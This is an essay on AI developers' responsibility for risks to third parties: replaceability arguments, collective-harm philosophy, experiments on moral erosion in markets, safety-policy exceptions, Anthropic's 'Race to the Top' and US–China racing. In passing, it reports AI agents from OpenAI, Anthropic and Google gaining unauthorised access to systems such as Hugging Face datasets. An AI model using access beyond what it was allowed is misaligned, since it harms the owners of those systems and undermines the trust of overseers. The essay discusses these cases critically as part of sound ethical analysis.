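For the same reasons, an unfavourable poll is not a formal refusal. A patient may think AI is developing too fast and still want the drug it finds. But at least in the United States, the polls do count against a developer who says people would surely agree if asked.

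### Objections to a special rule

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker thinks it is hypocritical to oppose AI for endangering people who have not agreed to the risk. People risk killing strangers whenever they drive to work, and may give someone the flu by talking to them. Decker concludes that risking other people's deaths cannot be wrong in itself, and adds that anyone who starts arguing about numbers has "acceded to consequentialism".

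Decker is right that it is permissible to impose some risks on people without their consent, but it doesn't follow that any large enough benefit justifies doing so. Frick's theory depends on probabilities and still forbids killing 8,000 named people to give everyone else $100. Driving is a poor model for frontier AI because drivers endanger one another under public rules, and governments know how dangerous driving is from decades of accidents. There is no such record for an AI catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that important aspects of unique complex systems are unpredictable, although it is often possible to say reasonably reliable things about them.

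Decker also argues that extinction only changes the timing of deaths, since everyone will die anyway. But the same is true of murder, which is wrong largely because of the years it takes away. His better argument is that AI might prevent those deaths, and he believes people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Perhaps many would, but a person's willingness to have dangerous surgery doesn't entitle him to impose it on his neighbour. Decker wants living people's preferences to count, which is a reason to find out what those preferences are and give people a say.

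Other defenders of acceleration reject the idea that causing harm is worse than allowing it. They consider it arbitrary for a rule to protect people whom AI might kill but not patients who die during a delay. This is a serious objection to an absolute ban on imposing risk without consent. But anyone who accepts it must also compare the deaths on each side, which can favour a short delay.

A developer's own moral judgement does not by itself justify endangering other people, many of whom disagree with it. Some defenders of such developers argue that every moral judgement finally rests on what someone finds acceptable, so there is nothing suspicious about a developer acting on its own. But if no one's view has special authority, the developer's has none either, and it needs some other reason for letting its decision settle what happens to everyone else.

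## Does it matter that someone else would do it anyway?

A developer can argue that its decision makes very little difference because a rival would release a similar model anyway. People made this replaceability argument before AI developers did. In October 2016, when members of the British parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the minister Boris Johnson answered that other Western countries would happily supply the weapons instead. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him alongside Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped to hide Enron's losses. Fastow said that if he had refused, Enron would have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it".

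### George and the weapons job

The best-known philosophical example comes from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist with small children and poor health, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but his colleague points out that the laboratory will fill the post anyway, probably with someone who has no scruples and will advance the research faster.

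A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would tell George to take the job because his family gains and the weapons arrive no sooner. By the same reasoning, a developer may release a model if a rival is certain to cause the same harm. But this permission depends entirely on the prediction about what others will do. If the job would stay unfilled for a year, or if George's refusal would lead two other chemists to refuse, a consequentialist might tell him to turn it down.

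On a rights-based view, if the hospital has a right that developer A not expose it to an attacker who could use the model to shut it down, rival B's plans do not cancel that right, because only the hospital can waive it. Similarly, a burglar who knows that a second burglar will arrive in an hour still steals the owner's silver, even though she would lose it either way. Some rights theorists make an exception when the victim is doomed anyway and harming her would save other people. A developer that relies on this exception has to say whom its release would save, so it is no longer arguing only that someone else would do the same.

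Williams thought consequentialists overlook that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around. Williams argued that a person who must drop such a commitment whenever someone else's plans change which action has the best consequences has lost his integrity. But Williams did not think integrity always outweighs consequences. In a companion example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but will free nineteen if a traveller, Jim, shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably do it.

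The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced something like George's choice. He left the atomic bomb project in 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, and his colleagues finished the work without him. Integrity can explain why Rotblat was right to leave, and why an AI researcher such as Coxon might resign from a company that will soon replace him. It is harder to apply to the company, which may have no conscience or commitments beyond those of its staff. A developer's refusal to take part also does nothing for the hospital if the attack happens anyway. A defender of integrity can answer that people who keep their commitments even when they could be replaced are the ones others can trust to hold back.

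### Acts that seem to make no difference

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagines 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 villagers are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The bandits later feel guilty, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he has made no noticeable difference to anybody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit must count his share of the total harm, even if it is too small for anyone to notice.

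Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the current through a thousand victims. No single press makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit argues that an act which harms nobody on its own may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

Parfit applied the same idea to a case closer to competition. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither gunman made a difference. If only the effects of each act counted, neither would have done wrong, although the victim would be alive if neither had fired. By Parfit's principle, both acted wrongly, and so would two developers that each release a model able to cause the same disaster.

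It applies less well when only A has released and B was ready to. B has done nothing to the hospital, so there is no set of harmful acts for A's release to belong to. But this is hardly a defence for A, because A is then the only developer that has harmed anyone.

Some philosophers doubt that such acts make no difference. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) describes a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers who buy a chicken change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for another 25 birds. A customer who does not know whether hers is the 25th purchase therefore causes one extra chicken to be ordered on average. For AI, the threshold might be the number of careless releases after which other developers stop testing for dangerous abilities. A developer cannot know whether its own release will cross that threshold, so it has to take into account a small chance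 of a large effect.

Kagan thought that even in the torturers' case, a victim would notice some of the button presses. Julia Nefsky replied in 2012 that there may be no such press, just as there may be no single hair whose loss makes a man bald. She later argued that a person can help bring about an outcome without making the difference, as long as the outcome is still open and might not happen if too few people act that way. On her view, A can help prevent a harm by waiting if it is still unsettled whether enough developers will hold back.

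### How much harm one release adds

Even a strict consequentialist has to work out how much less harm a developer adds when a rival might cause similar harm anyway. Suppose A's early release would cause 100 units of expected harm. If A waits, there is a 60% chance that B will make a similar release, so waiting leaves 60 units of expected harm. The harm A adds by releasing early also depends on whether a second release would do further damage and on how A's choice affects B.

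| Type of harm | Chance that B releases if A does | Harm if A releases | Harm if A waits | Harm that A adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can happen only once | any | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| adds up | 0.3 | 130 | 60 | 70 |
| adds up | 0.6 | 160 | 60 | 100 |
| adds up | 0.8 | 180 | 60 | 120 |

When the harm can happen only once, B's release does no further damage after A's, and A adds 40. That is less than half of what A would be responsible for without a rival, and it would be zero only if B were certain to release.

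When the harms from both releases add together, B's existence may be no defence for A at all. If B's chance of releasing stays at 0.6 whatever A does, A adds the full 100. If A's release raises B's chance to 0.8, perhaps because B now fears losing its customers, A adds 120, more than if it had no rival. A could also deter B by taking the market first, as in the row with 0.3. But A would add nothing only if B were certain to release if A waits and certain not to if A goes ahead.

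Most of the harms in this dispute add up. Attackers with two models can break into more hospitals than attackers with one, and a second data centre adds more noise. Extinction can happen only once, but the *risks* of extinction nearly add up while they are small. If two models each carry an independent 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the combined chance is 1.99 per cent. The once-only row applies when both models would do the same damage to the same people, for example by giving the same attacker a method he needs only once.

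A developer that discounts the harm it causes because a competitor might cause it anyway must discount its benefits too. Suppose developer A's release would bring the public 80 units of benefit and 100 of harm, and there is a 0.6 probability that developer B would bring about both if A waited. If neither the benefit nor the harm can occur twice, A's release adds an expected 32 units of benefit and 40 of harm. The harm still exceeds the benefit, and by the same ratio as if B did not exist.

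If A also earns a profit of 10 units, the release has a net value of 80 + 10 − 100 = −10 without B. With B as a competitor, A might calculate 32 + 10 − 40 = 2 and decide to release. The total is positive only because A counted its full profit. If A waited, B's investors would earn similar profits with probability 0.6, and a consequentialist has no reason to prefer A's investors to B's. Discounting the profit to 4 gives 32 + 4 − 40 = −4.

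### Would the rival really do the same?

Developers have often caught up with one another within a year. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and competitors took until roughly the following spring to offer models that many users considered its equal. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. A developer that permanently abandons a line of research can therefore expect someone else to pursue it, but one that delays a release by six weeks cannot assume that a competitor will release a similar model by the original date.

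The o1 episode also shows how releasing a model can make a rival more likely to develop a similar one. OpenAI had demonstrated that the approach worked, which probably encouraged others to invest in it. If so, DeepSeek's speed was partly a result of OpenAI's decision, and it is poor evidence of what DeepSeek would have done if OpenAI had not released the model.

A rival can also match a model's test scores without causing the same harm. No competitor was about to break into the same five Hugging Face datasets in the week that OpenAI's agents did. Anthropic and Google also had cases of unauthorised access, but those added to the harm instead of replacing it. In the Raine case, OpenAI could use the replaceability claim only by showing that Adam would have turned to another chatbot and received much the same answers.

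The effect of a leading developer withdrawing altogether is harder to predict. Competitors would hire its staff and could take over its customers and chips, so they might speed up. But they might also slow down, because they would no longer have its products to copy or its next launch to fear. A company that gave up billions in revenue because it thought the work too dangerous might also influence legislators and its competitors' employees. No frontier developer has stopped, so nobody has observed which of these effects would be stronger.

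When one group has held back from dangerous work, others have sometimes done the same and sometimes gone ahead. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and by most accounts their colleagues observed it until a conference at Asilomar agreed on precautions the next year. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union, which later signed the treaty banning them, secretly ran a huge programme. Frontier AI developers have impatient customers and some of their competitors are in rival countries, whereas the biologists had no customers waiting and could fairly easily learn what other laboratories were doing.

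Societies can also restrict a technology after it has spread. In *Is AI dominance inevitable?*, Eisikovits notes that smartphones and social media seemed a fact of life for teenagers until evidence of harm to their mental health led school districts across the United States to ban phones. He also points out that AI companies have an obvious interest in the belief that AI is inevitable, because they make money from its adoption. That interest doesn't make the belief false, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence about the specific rival and release in question. Eisikovits finds the inevitability argument more compelling in national security, though he warns that it favours an arms race over arms control.

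### A prediction that makes itself true

In a stag hunt, A and B each release early only if they expect the other to, so with the same technology and market they may both release early or both wait, depending on what they expect. If each thinks the other is 90 per cent likely to release early, both do, and both predictions seem correct. If each thinks the other is only 10 per cent likely to, both wait, and their predictions again seem correct.

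In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that mistreats Emma, a conscious computer emulation of a human brain. The company defends itself by saying that less ethical companies would otherwise get ahead and treat such minds worse. Bradley and Saad call this reasoning "perversely self-fulfilling" because companies that all act on it create the competition each of them fears, and the reason for it would disappear if they all ignored it. Their objection also applies when the victims are human third parties, because it concerns the companies' reasoning and not who is harmed.

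A developer can answer that it does not control what its rivals believe. If B has already decided to release, it will do so however it reached that decision, and A has to take that as given when it chooses. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that the replaceability claim must be false. Bradley and Saad allow that the reasoning may not be decisively shown to be unacceptable just because it is self-fulfilling.

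But B can say the same about A. If the reply justified A's release, it would justify B's too, and a hospital harmed by both would have no complaint against either, although neither would have acted without the other. Parfit's principle rules out that result. The reply is weakest for the leading developer, which has less ground for saying that it is only responding to others. Bradley and Saad argue that the leading company has a special burden not to contribute to a dangerous race. A developer that tells investors and governments that nobody will ever slow down helps to make that true.

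### Experiments with mice, vaccines and flights

In a 2020 study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Falk and colleagues tested how people behave when they can believe that someone else will do the harm. Each of 124 participants, mainly students, chose alone whether to take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live. Forty-six per cent took the money.

Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. If even one member took the money, all eight mice died. This time 58.6 per cent took it, a difference that was only modestly significant (p = 0.04). But all 16 groups had at least one member who took the money, so every mouse died.

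Participants who thought their own choice was less likely to decide the mice's fate were more likely to take the €10. From these answers, Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9 per cent would have killed eight mice if the decision had been theirs alone, and that participants valued eight mouse lives at about €71 on average. So people caused an outcome for €10 each that most of them would have refused to cause alone.

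The researchers repeated the experiment with a choice between €10 for oneself and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation, 58.3 per cent did (p = 0.004), and no group donated anything. In a surprise second round, after group members had learned that others would take the money, selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups and hardly at all among people who decided alone.

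In a version where people chose one after another, nearly 95 per cent of those who knew that someone had already destroyed the donation took the money. Here the replaceability claim was certain to be true, because refusing could no longer help the charity. A consequentialist would see nothing wrong with taking the money at that point. The blame would fall on whoever chose first, which in AI is the developer who releases before its rivals.

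In the mouse groups, 17.9 per cent of the people who were certain that their choice would change nothing still turned down the money.

The participants did not seem to invent the excuse to suit themselves. They overestimated how much their own choices mattered, and uninvolved observers made similar estimates. Developers may use the excuse more freely, because a company can gain billions by believing that it is replaceable.

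Competition in a market has a stronger effect. In Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman's *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, each trade between participants cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. When each trader could exchange only one unit, 16 per cent attempted trades that would earn them almost nothing and do comparatively large harm. When each could trade three units in a market three times the size, 32 per cent did. When any one trader could serve the entire market, so that nobody could prevent a trade by abstaining, 83 per cent did.

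To test whether the harm came from a few unscrupulous traders who took all the business, Ziegler and colleagues ran a market only for people with similar, middling moral preferences, and it went just as badly. When they showed some traders evidence that more of their competitors were active, those traders became more active too. Yet participants considered the trades about equally inappropriate in all the markets, so they still disapproved of the harm they were causing.

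Bartling and Özdemir (2023) are more hopeful. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, they report results consistent with the possibility that a clear social norm can limit the effect of the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. The working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) stated more firmly that participants did not use the excuse when a norm marked the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, it reported, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could step in.

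*Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) investigates this conflict with a survey of 2,369 people in Germany. Respondents chose, among other things, between a cheap flight and a cleaner but more expensive train journey, and the researchers carried out some of the choices by paying out money or funding cuts in emissions. Some respondents first read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take the seat. In preliminary results, reading this led more people to choose the option with higher emissions, especially for travel and clothing. It also made them think selfish choices were more common and lowered the amount they would pay to avoid the emissions. If these results hold up, the excuse can weaken the norm that is supposed to keep people from acting on it.

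These experiments can't show whether the excuse is a good one, since people may behave worse whether or not the argument is sound. They do suggest that relying on disapproval alone to restrain AI developers is risky. The traders in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment disapproved of what they were doing, just as some developers publicly regret the race they are in.

### The claim in company policy

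Several frontier developers have written a version of the replaceability claim into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards required before releasing a model that could help cause severe harm. The April 2025 version allowed the company to adjust these requirements if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

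These conditions avoid some of the mistakes in the ordinary excuse. OpenAI could not act on a guess about a rival's plans, because the rival would have to have released its model already. The condition about overall risk also rightly makes OpenAI consider how much harm a second release would add. If OpenAI applied it strictly, it could seldom use the clause for harms that add up, because a second unguarded model can endanger a hospital even when a first is already available.

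The promise to keep safeguards more protective than the rival's is much weaker. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts at misuse and the rival's stop 50 per cent. OpenAI could let its own fall to 60 per cent and still keep this promise, but 40 attempts in 100 would then succeed instead of one. Only the condition about overall risk could rule this out, and under the framework OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

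An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, contained a similar exception. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that it would then add little to the risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this exception also applied if a rival was only on track to pass the threshold soon, so Anthropic could have invoked it based on a forecast.

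Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in 2025, placed a model at the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. A model that matched what attackers could already get elsewhere would not qualify.

It is often sensible to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available. If a model only repeats what any chemistry textbook contains, withholding it protects nobody. But each release becomes part of what is "already available" when the next developer makes its comparison. Suppose ten models are released in turn, each raises the risk by 5 per cent over the level before it, and every developer considers 5 per cent too little to matter. All ten models are released, and the risk ends up 63 per cent higher than when the first developer began. A developer that measured its model against the risk before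 the first release would see the whole increase.

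## Is it better that a more careful company or country gets there first?

A developer that can't show that a rival would do the same harm may instead argue that the rival would do more harm. On this view, outsiders are safer if a careful company or a democratic country builds advanced AI before a reckless company or a dictatorship does. The developer admits that its work is dangerous but defends it as the lesser evil.

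### Four conditions

Suppose a wildfire is heading for a village, and a firefighter burns a farmer's field to make a firebreak. The farmer hasn't agreed to this and loses her crop, but most people would accept it on four conditions. The village must really be in danger of something worse than a burnt field. Burning the field must be likely to stop the fire. There must be no way to stop it that does less harm, such as digging a trench. And the harm must be in proportion to what it prevents, so the firefighter could not burn down an occupied house to save a few barns.

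Even when a firefighter is right to burn a farmer's field to stop a fire from spreading, the farmer can expect someone to pay for her crop. If the firefighter started the fire himself, burning the field may still be the best thing he can do, but that doesn't excuse him for starting the fire. Similarly, a company that joins an AI race to make it safer may also speed it up, and so add to the danger it joined to reduce.

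### A careful company joins the race

Amodei restated Anthropic's founding argument in November 2026. He wrote that he had come to believe the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, so a company that built AI carefully, published its safety methods and argued for sensible rules could leave the world safer than if it had never existed. In this "Race to the Top", the company is meant to lower the risk largely by getting rivals to adopt its precautions. Amodei denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

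Joining changes the risk of a catastrophe in two ways. The careful company might win, and its presence might change how its rivals behave. Let *r* be the risk if the company stays out, *p* its chance of winning if it joins, *c* the risk if it wins, and *R* the risk if a rival wins after the company has joined. Joining lowers the risk only if

*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *R* < *r*

Suppose the risk is 10 per cent if the company stays out of the race and 4 per cent if it joins and wins, and that it has a 30 per cent chance of winning. The cases in which it wins contribute 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points to the overall risk. To keep the total from exceeding 10 per cent, the other 70 per cent of cases can contribute at most 8.8 points. Joining therefore increases the overall risk if the risk when a rival wins is above 8.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 12.6 per cent.

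The table gives this limit for other chances of winning, and for a company that is only slightly more careful than its rivals.

| Company's chance of winning | Limit on rivals' risk if the company's own risk is 4% | Limit if its own risk is 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| 30% | 12.6% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 16% | 11% |
| 70% | 24% | 12.3% |

A very careful company that is likely to win can reduce the overall risk even if it makes its rivals a good deal more reckless, but a company that is only slightly more careful can't. Mowshowitz places Anthropic closer to the slightly more careful company. He thinks it is racing to superintelligence and to the top at once, and that this is a poor deal because its "top" is still "woefully inadequate". In the formula, the company's own risk is also the risk it would run with rivals close behind, which may be higher than if it had plenty of time.

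If rivals copy enough of the company's precautions to cut their risk from, say, 10 to 9 per cent, joining the race lowers the total risk even if the company has no chance of finishing first. This is why Amodei can say that the Race to the Top is different from an ordinary race.

A lesser-evil justification requires more than a tiny reduction in risk. If the rivals' risk rises to 12.5 per cent in the first example, joining cuts the total only from 10 per cent to 9.95 per cent, which is hardly a reason to endanger anyone. Suppose instead that joining must cut the total by at least a quarter, to 7.5 per cent. The rivals' risk then can't be higher than 9 per cent. If it stayed at 10 per cent, the total would still be 8.2 per cent, so the company would have to make its rivals safer as well as being careful itself.

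The formula applies to a single catastrophe that the winner might cause. Break-ins add up, so to offset the ones its own agents commit, Anthropic would have to prevent a greater number by its rivals.

### Have rivals copied Anthropic's precautions?

Part of Amodei's evidence comes from recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name a practice or a company, so outsiders can't check the claim. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

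The public record fits the theory fairly well. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind and Meta later issued their own. But the British government had asked developers for safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and at the next summit, in Seoul, many companies promised to publish them. Some of these companies might have published policies without Anthropic's example.

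A company's example can also spread exceptions to safety rules. Six months after Anthropic adopted a clause allowing weaker safeguards in response to a careless rival, OpenAI adopted a similar one. Nobody has shown that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, but a company whose good practices influence its rivals should expect its weaker practices to influence them too.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who get roughly the same access as employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. According to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposals. Amodei notes that a White House accord later advocated similar steps across the industry. These responses are encouraging, but a rival adopts the practice only when it gives outside evaluators this kind of access.

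Anthropic's own restraint is better documented. In April 2026 it held back a model called Mythos Preview when there was "real money to be made", as the computer scientist David Bau put it in *Dario's weird race to the top* (2026). Bau took this as a sign that the Race to the Top was working, "at least so far". The decision shows that Anthropic was willing to bear a cost, but the strategy also requires its rivals to be willing to bear one.

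Google may be a test of this. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases came before Anthropic announced its own pause on general releases on 30 November, so Google had not yet ignored Anthropic's example. It will have done so if it continues at the same pace.

### Has Anthropic made the race faster?

Amodei admits the main difficulty with the Race to the Top, which is that being ahead lets a company pull others up with more force but "also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly and made many mistakes, but that its record supports the strategy overall.

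Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher sympathetic to Anthropic, left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to help design the character of the company's models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that Anthropic's researchers have played a meaningful part in speeding up AI, for example through Amodei's work on the early GPT models. That work predates Anthropic, but later developments at the company also suggest acceleration. Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, at Anthropic and elsewhere.

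Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 but held it back until 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. It gave up a possible lead by waiting, but this did not prevent the race that ChatGPT set off. There is some evidence that early investors thought the company had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities at all. Carlsmith says that breaking such a promise would be bad, but he distinguishes this from being sincerely reluctant and later overcoming that reluctance.

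Nobody can observe what the AI industry would be like without Anthropic, but when Carlsmith imagines it, he feels worse about it than about the industry as it is. He adds that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, and others might be working for governments or non-profits. Ignoring these alternatives would make Anthropic look more valuable than it is.

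### Does the careful company have to lead?

Amodei's own argument creates a problem for the third condition. He writes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If being ahead accelerates the field, a company that deliberately stayed slightly behind might do less harm and keep much of its influence. Anthropic would have to show that the influence it gains by leading is worth the extra acceleration.

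A careful organisation could also stay out of the race and work on evaluation, advocacy or safety research. The usual reply is that safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to help with the research. That is a good reason to give them access to such models, but a weaker reason for them to work at the company that sells the models, especially once outside evaluators can get similar access.

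Even a company in the lead has less harmful options. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard's proposal that the laboratory with the top model promise not to use it for frontier AI research, while giving everyone else access. Howard says the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a rival could use the model to build a better one. Wide access would also help attackers. Howard himself does not want AI's self-improvement to slow down. He criticizes Anthropic for saying it wants a slowdown while using its best model for frontier AI research.

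Anthropic has since taken a small step in that direction. It may not use a newly trained model that advances the frontier to develop future models for the new model's first 14 days, except in safety work. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Keeping to this rule while AI was taking over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The group thinks Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These are medians from an uncertain model, but they suggest that a delay can hurt a company and still give outsiders very little extra time.

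### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith's essay is unusual because he accepts most of the critics' premises. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He does not believe any developer has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human.

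He also argues that better medicine and faster growth do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. He thinks this is probably true even for someone who cares only about people now alive, because a delay of at least a few years would serve them better. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else might build it anyway. He warns that people can misuse even this justification, for example if they mostly want to be "part of the action".

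Even so, Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. A frontier company can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, share what it finds, set an example for the industry and support regulation. He judges that these actions outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, although he is less sure of this than he would like. He is also wary of any version of the argument in which doing the right thing cripples Anthropic's business.

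One objection is that Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every developer to follow, which is not to race. Carlsmith answers that some developers plan to race whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint would not lead them to hold back. This is a fair answer if those developers are close behind, but if they are years behind, restraint would gain years of time, and the answer no longer justifies continuing at full speed.

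One commenter said that the essay reads like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic and accused Carlsmith of convoluted reasoning. Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the objections differently. Someone can consistently believe that a government should stop a company and that they can do good by working there in the meantime, just as a doctor may join an army whose war she opposes. But the essay defends Carlsmith's decision to join better than it defends the company's decision to keep building. He says that his choice does not depend on whether Anthropic does more good than harm overall.

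Carlsmith also acknowledges that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or published safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so if necessary. One reader asked him what conditions would make that the right choice, and another wondered whether investors would replace Amodei with someone who would maximise profits. According to a note beneath the second question, a trust meant to protect Anthropic's mission controlled three of five board seats as of November 2024, but a large enough majority of shareholders could perhaps change the trust's structure first.

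### The company as judge in its own case

In the example with a 30 per cent chance of winning, joining helps if the rivals' risk rises from 10 to 12 per cent and hurts if it rises to 13. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe that precisely. AI researchers' median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent depending on how a survey question was worded. At present the company makes this judgement itself, so it has a lot of room to reach the answer that suits it.

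Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but says that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and that Amodei's proposals would all benefit the company. These facts show a conflict of interest, though a proposal can benefit both Anthropic and outsiders. Karpf's claim about Amodei's priorities has become harder to defend in its strong form. Two months after Karpf wrote, Anthropic delayed its next model and paused general releases, which a company that always put commerce first would not have done.

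Outside evaluators could make the judgement more independent, but Karpf doubts that embedded ones would. He argues that an evaluator who sits in Anthropic's office and earns a fifth of what its employees earn will eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's backers raised evaluators' pay to match that of its staff, he argues, they would hardly be independent either. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, and thinks such monitoring works only when a government requires it. A company could partly meet this objection by giving up control over who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them.

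Employees who hold shares have a similar conflict, since a decision that a model is safe to release can make them richer. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* suggested that shares might make a cautious employee more persuasive inside the company, because colleagues would see that caution costs her money too. But the commenter thought that someone speaking to the public should be as free of such interests as possible.

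Several companies have thought of themselves as the careful newcomer. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop AI safely, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they doubted its approach to safety. Each group may have been right about the company it distrusted. But each time, the industry gained another competitor, and people outside the industry had no part in deciding whether the newcomer was really more careful.

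Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. The promise can reassure outsiders only if they know what evidence would convince the company and who would examine that evidence.

### Democracies and authoritarian states

The argument about countries is similar, but the feared winner is a government. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", by which he mainly means China. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, made the same case to a Senate committee in December 2025, saying that decisions made now will determine whether advanced systems come from democracies with the rule of law or from authoritarian states. Anthropic added in a May 2026 policy paper that the countries that lead in AI can shape its rules and norms.

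The fear behind these statements is reasonable. An authoritarian government with AI far more capable than anyone else's could watch its whole population, break into other countries' systems and perhaps overpower their armies. Its citizens, who already could not vote it out, would have even less chance of removing it.

But a reasonable fear does not satisfy all four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to build AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists them: AGI can be built soon, it would give whoever controls it enough power to dominate everyone else, the country's safety and prosperity depend on who gets that power, and somebody else is racing or likely to race.

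Even if all four are true, they show only that racing is in the country's own interest. To show that racing is morally right, its defenders also have to show that the world would be much better off if that country won. They might argue, for example, that a democracy is much less likely to abuse its power over others.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. If they are right, a Chinese win is less certain than advocates of racing suggest, and American racing could help to bring it about. A defender of racing can reply that a government's intentions are hard to observe and may change quickly once it sees what the technology can do. That is a reason to prepare in case China races, but not to start a race.

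Concern about China has also grown without becoming much more specific. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policymakers worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of AI in general, then focused on China as a state that might reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks why American leaders treat AI models as decisive and pay so little attention to manufacturing, energy or alliances.

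### How far ahead is the United States?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites figures from the research group Epoch that put Chinese models about seven months behind the American frontier on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, so the article adds about two months to the lead. Amodei similarly writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

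The American lead is not longer partly because Chinese companies learn from American ones. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger model, which costs much less than making the same discoveries again. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should put them about 13 months ahead, but the institute thinks distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months.

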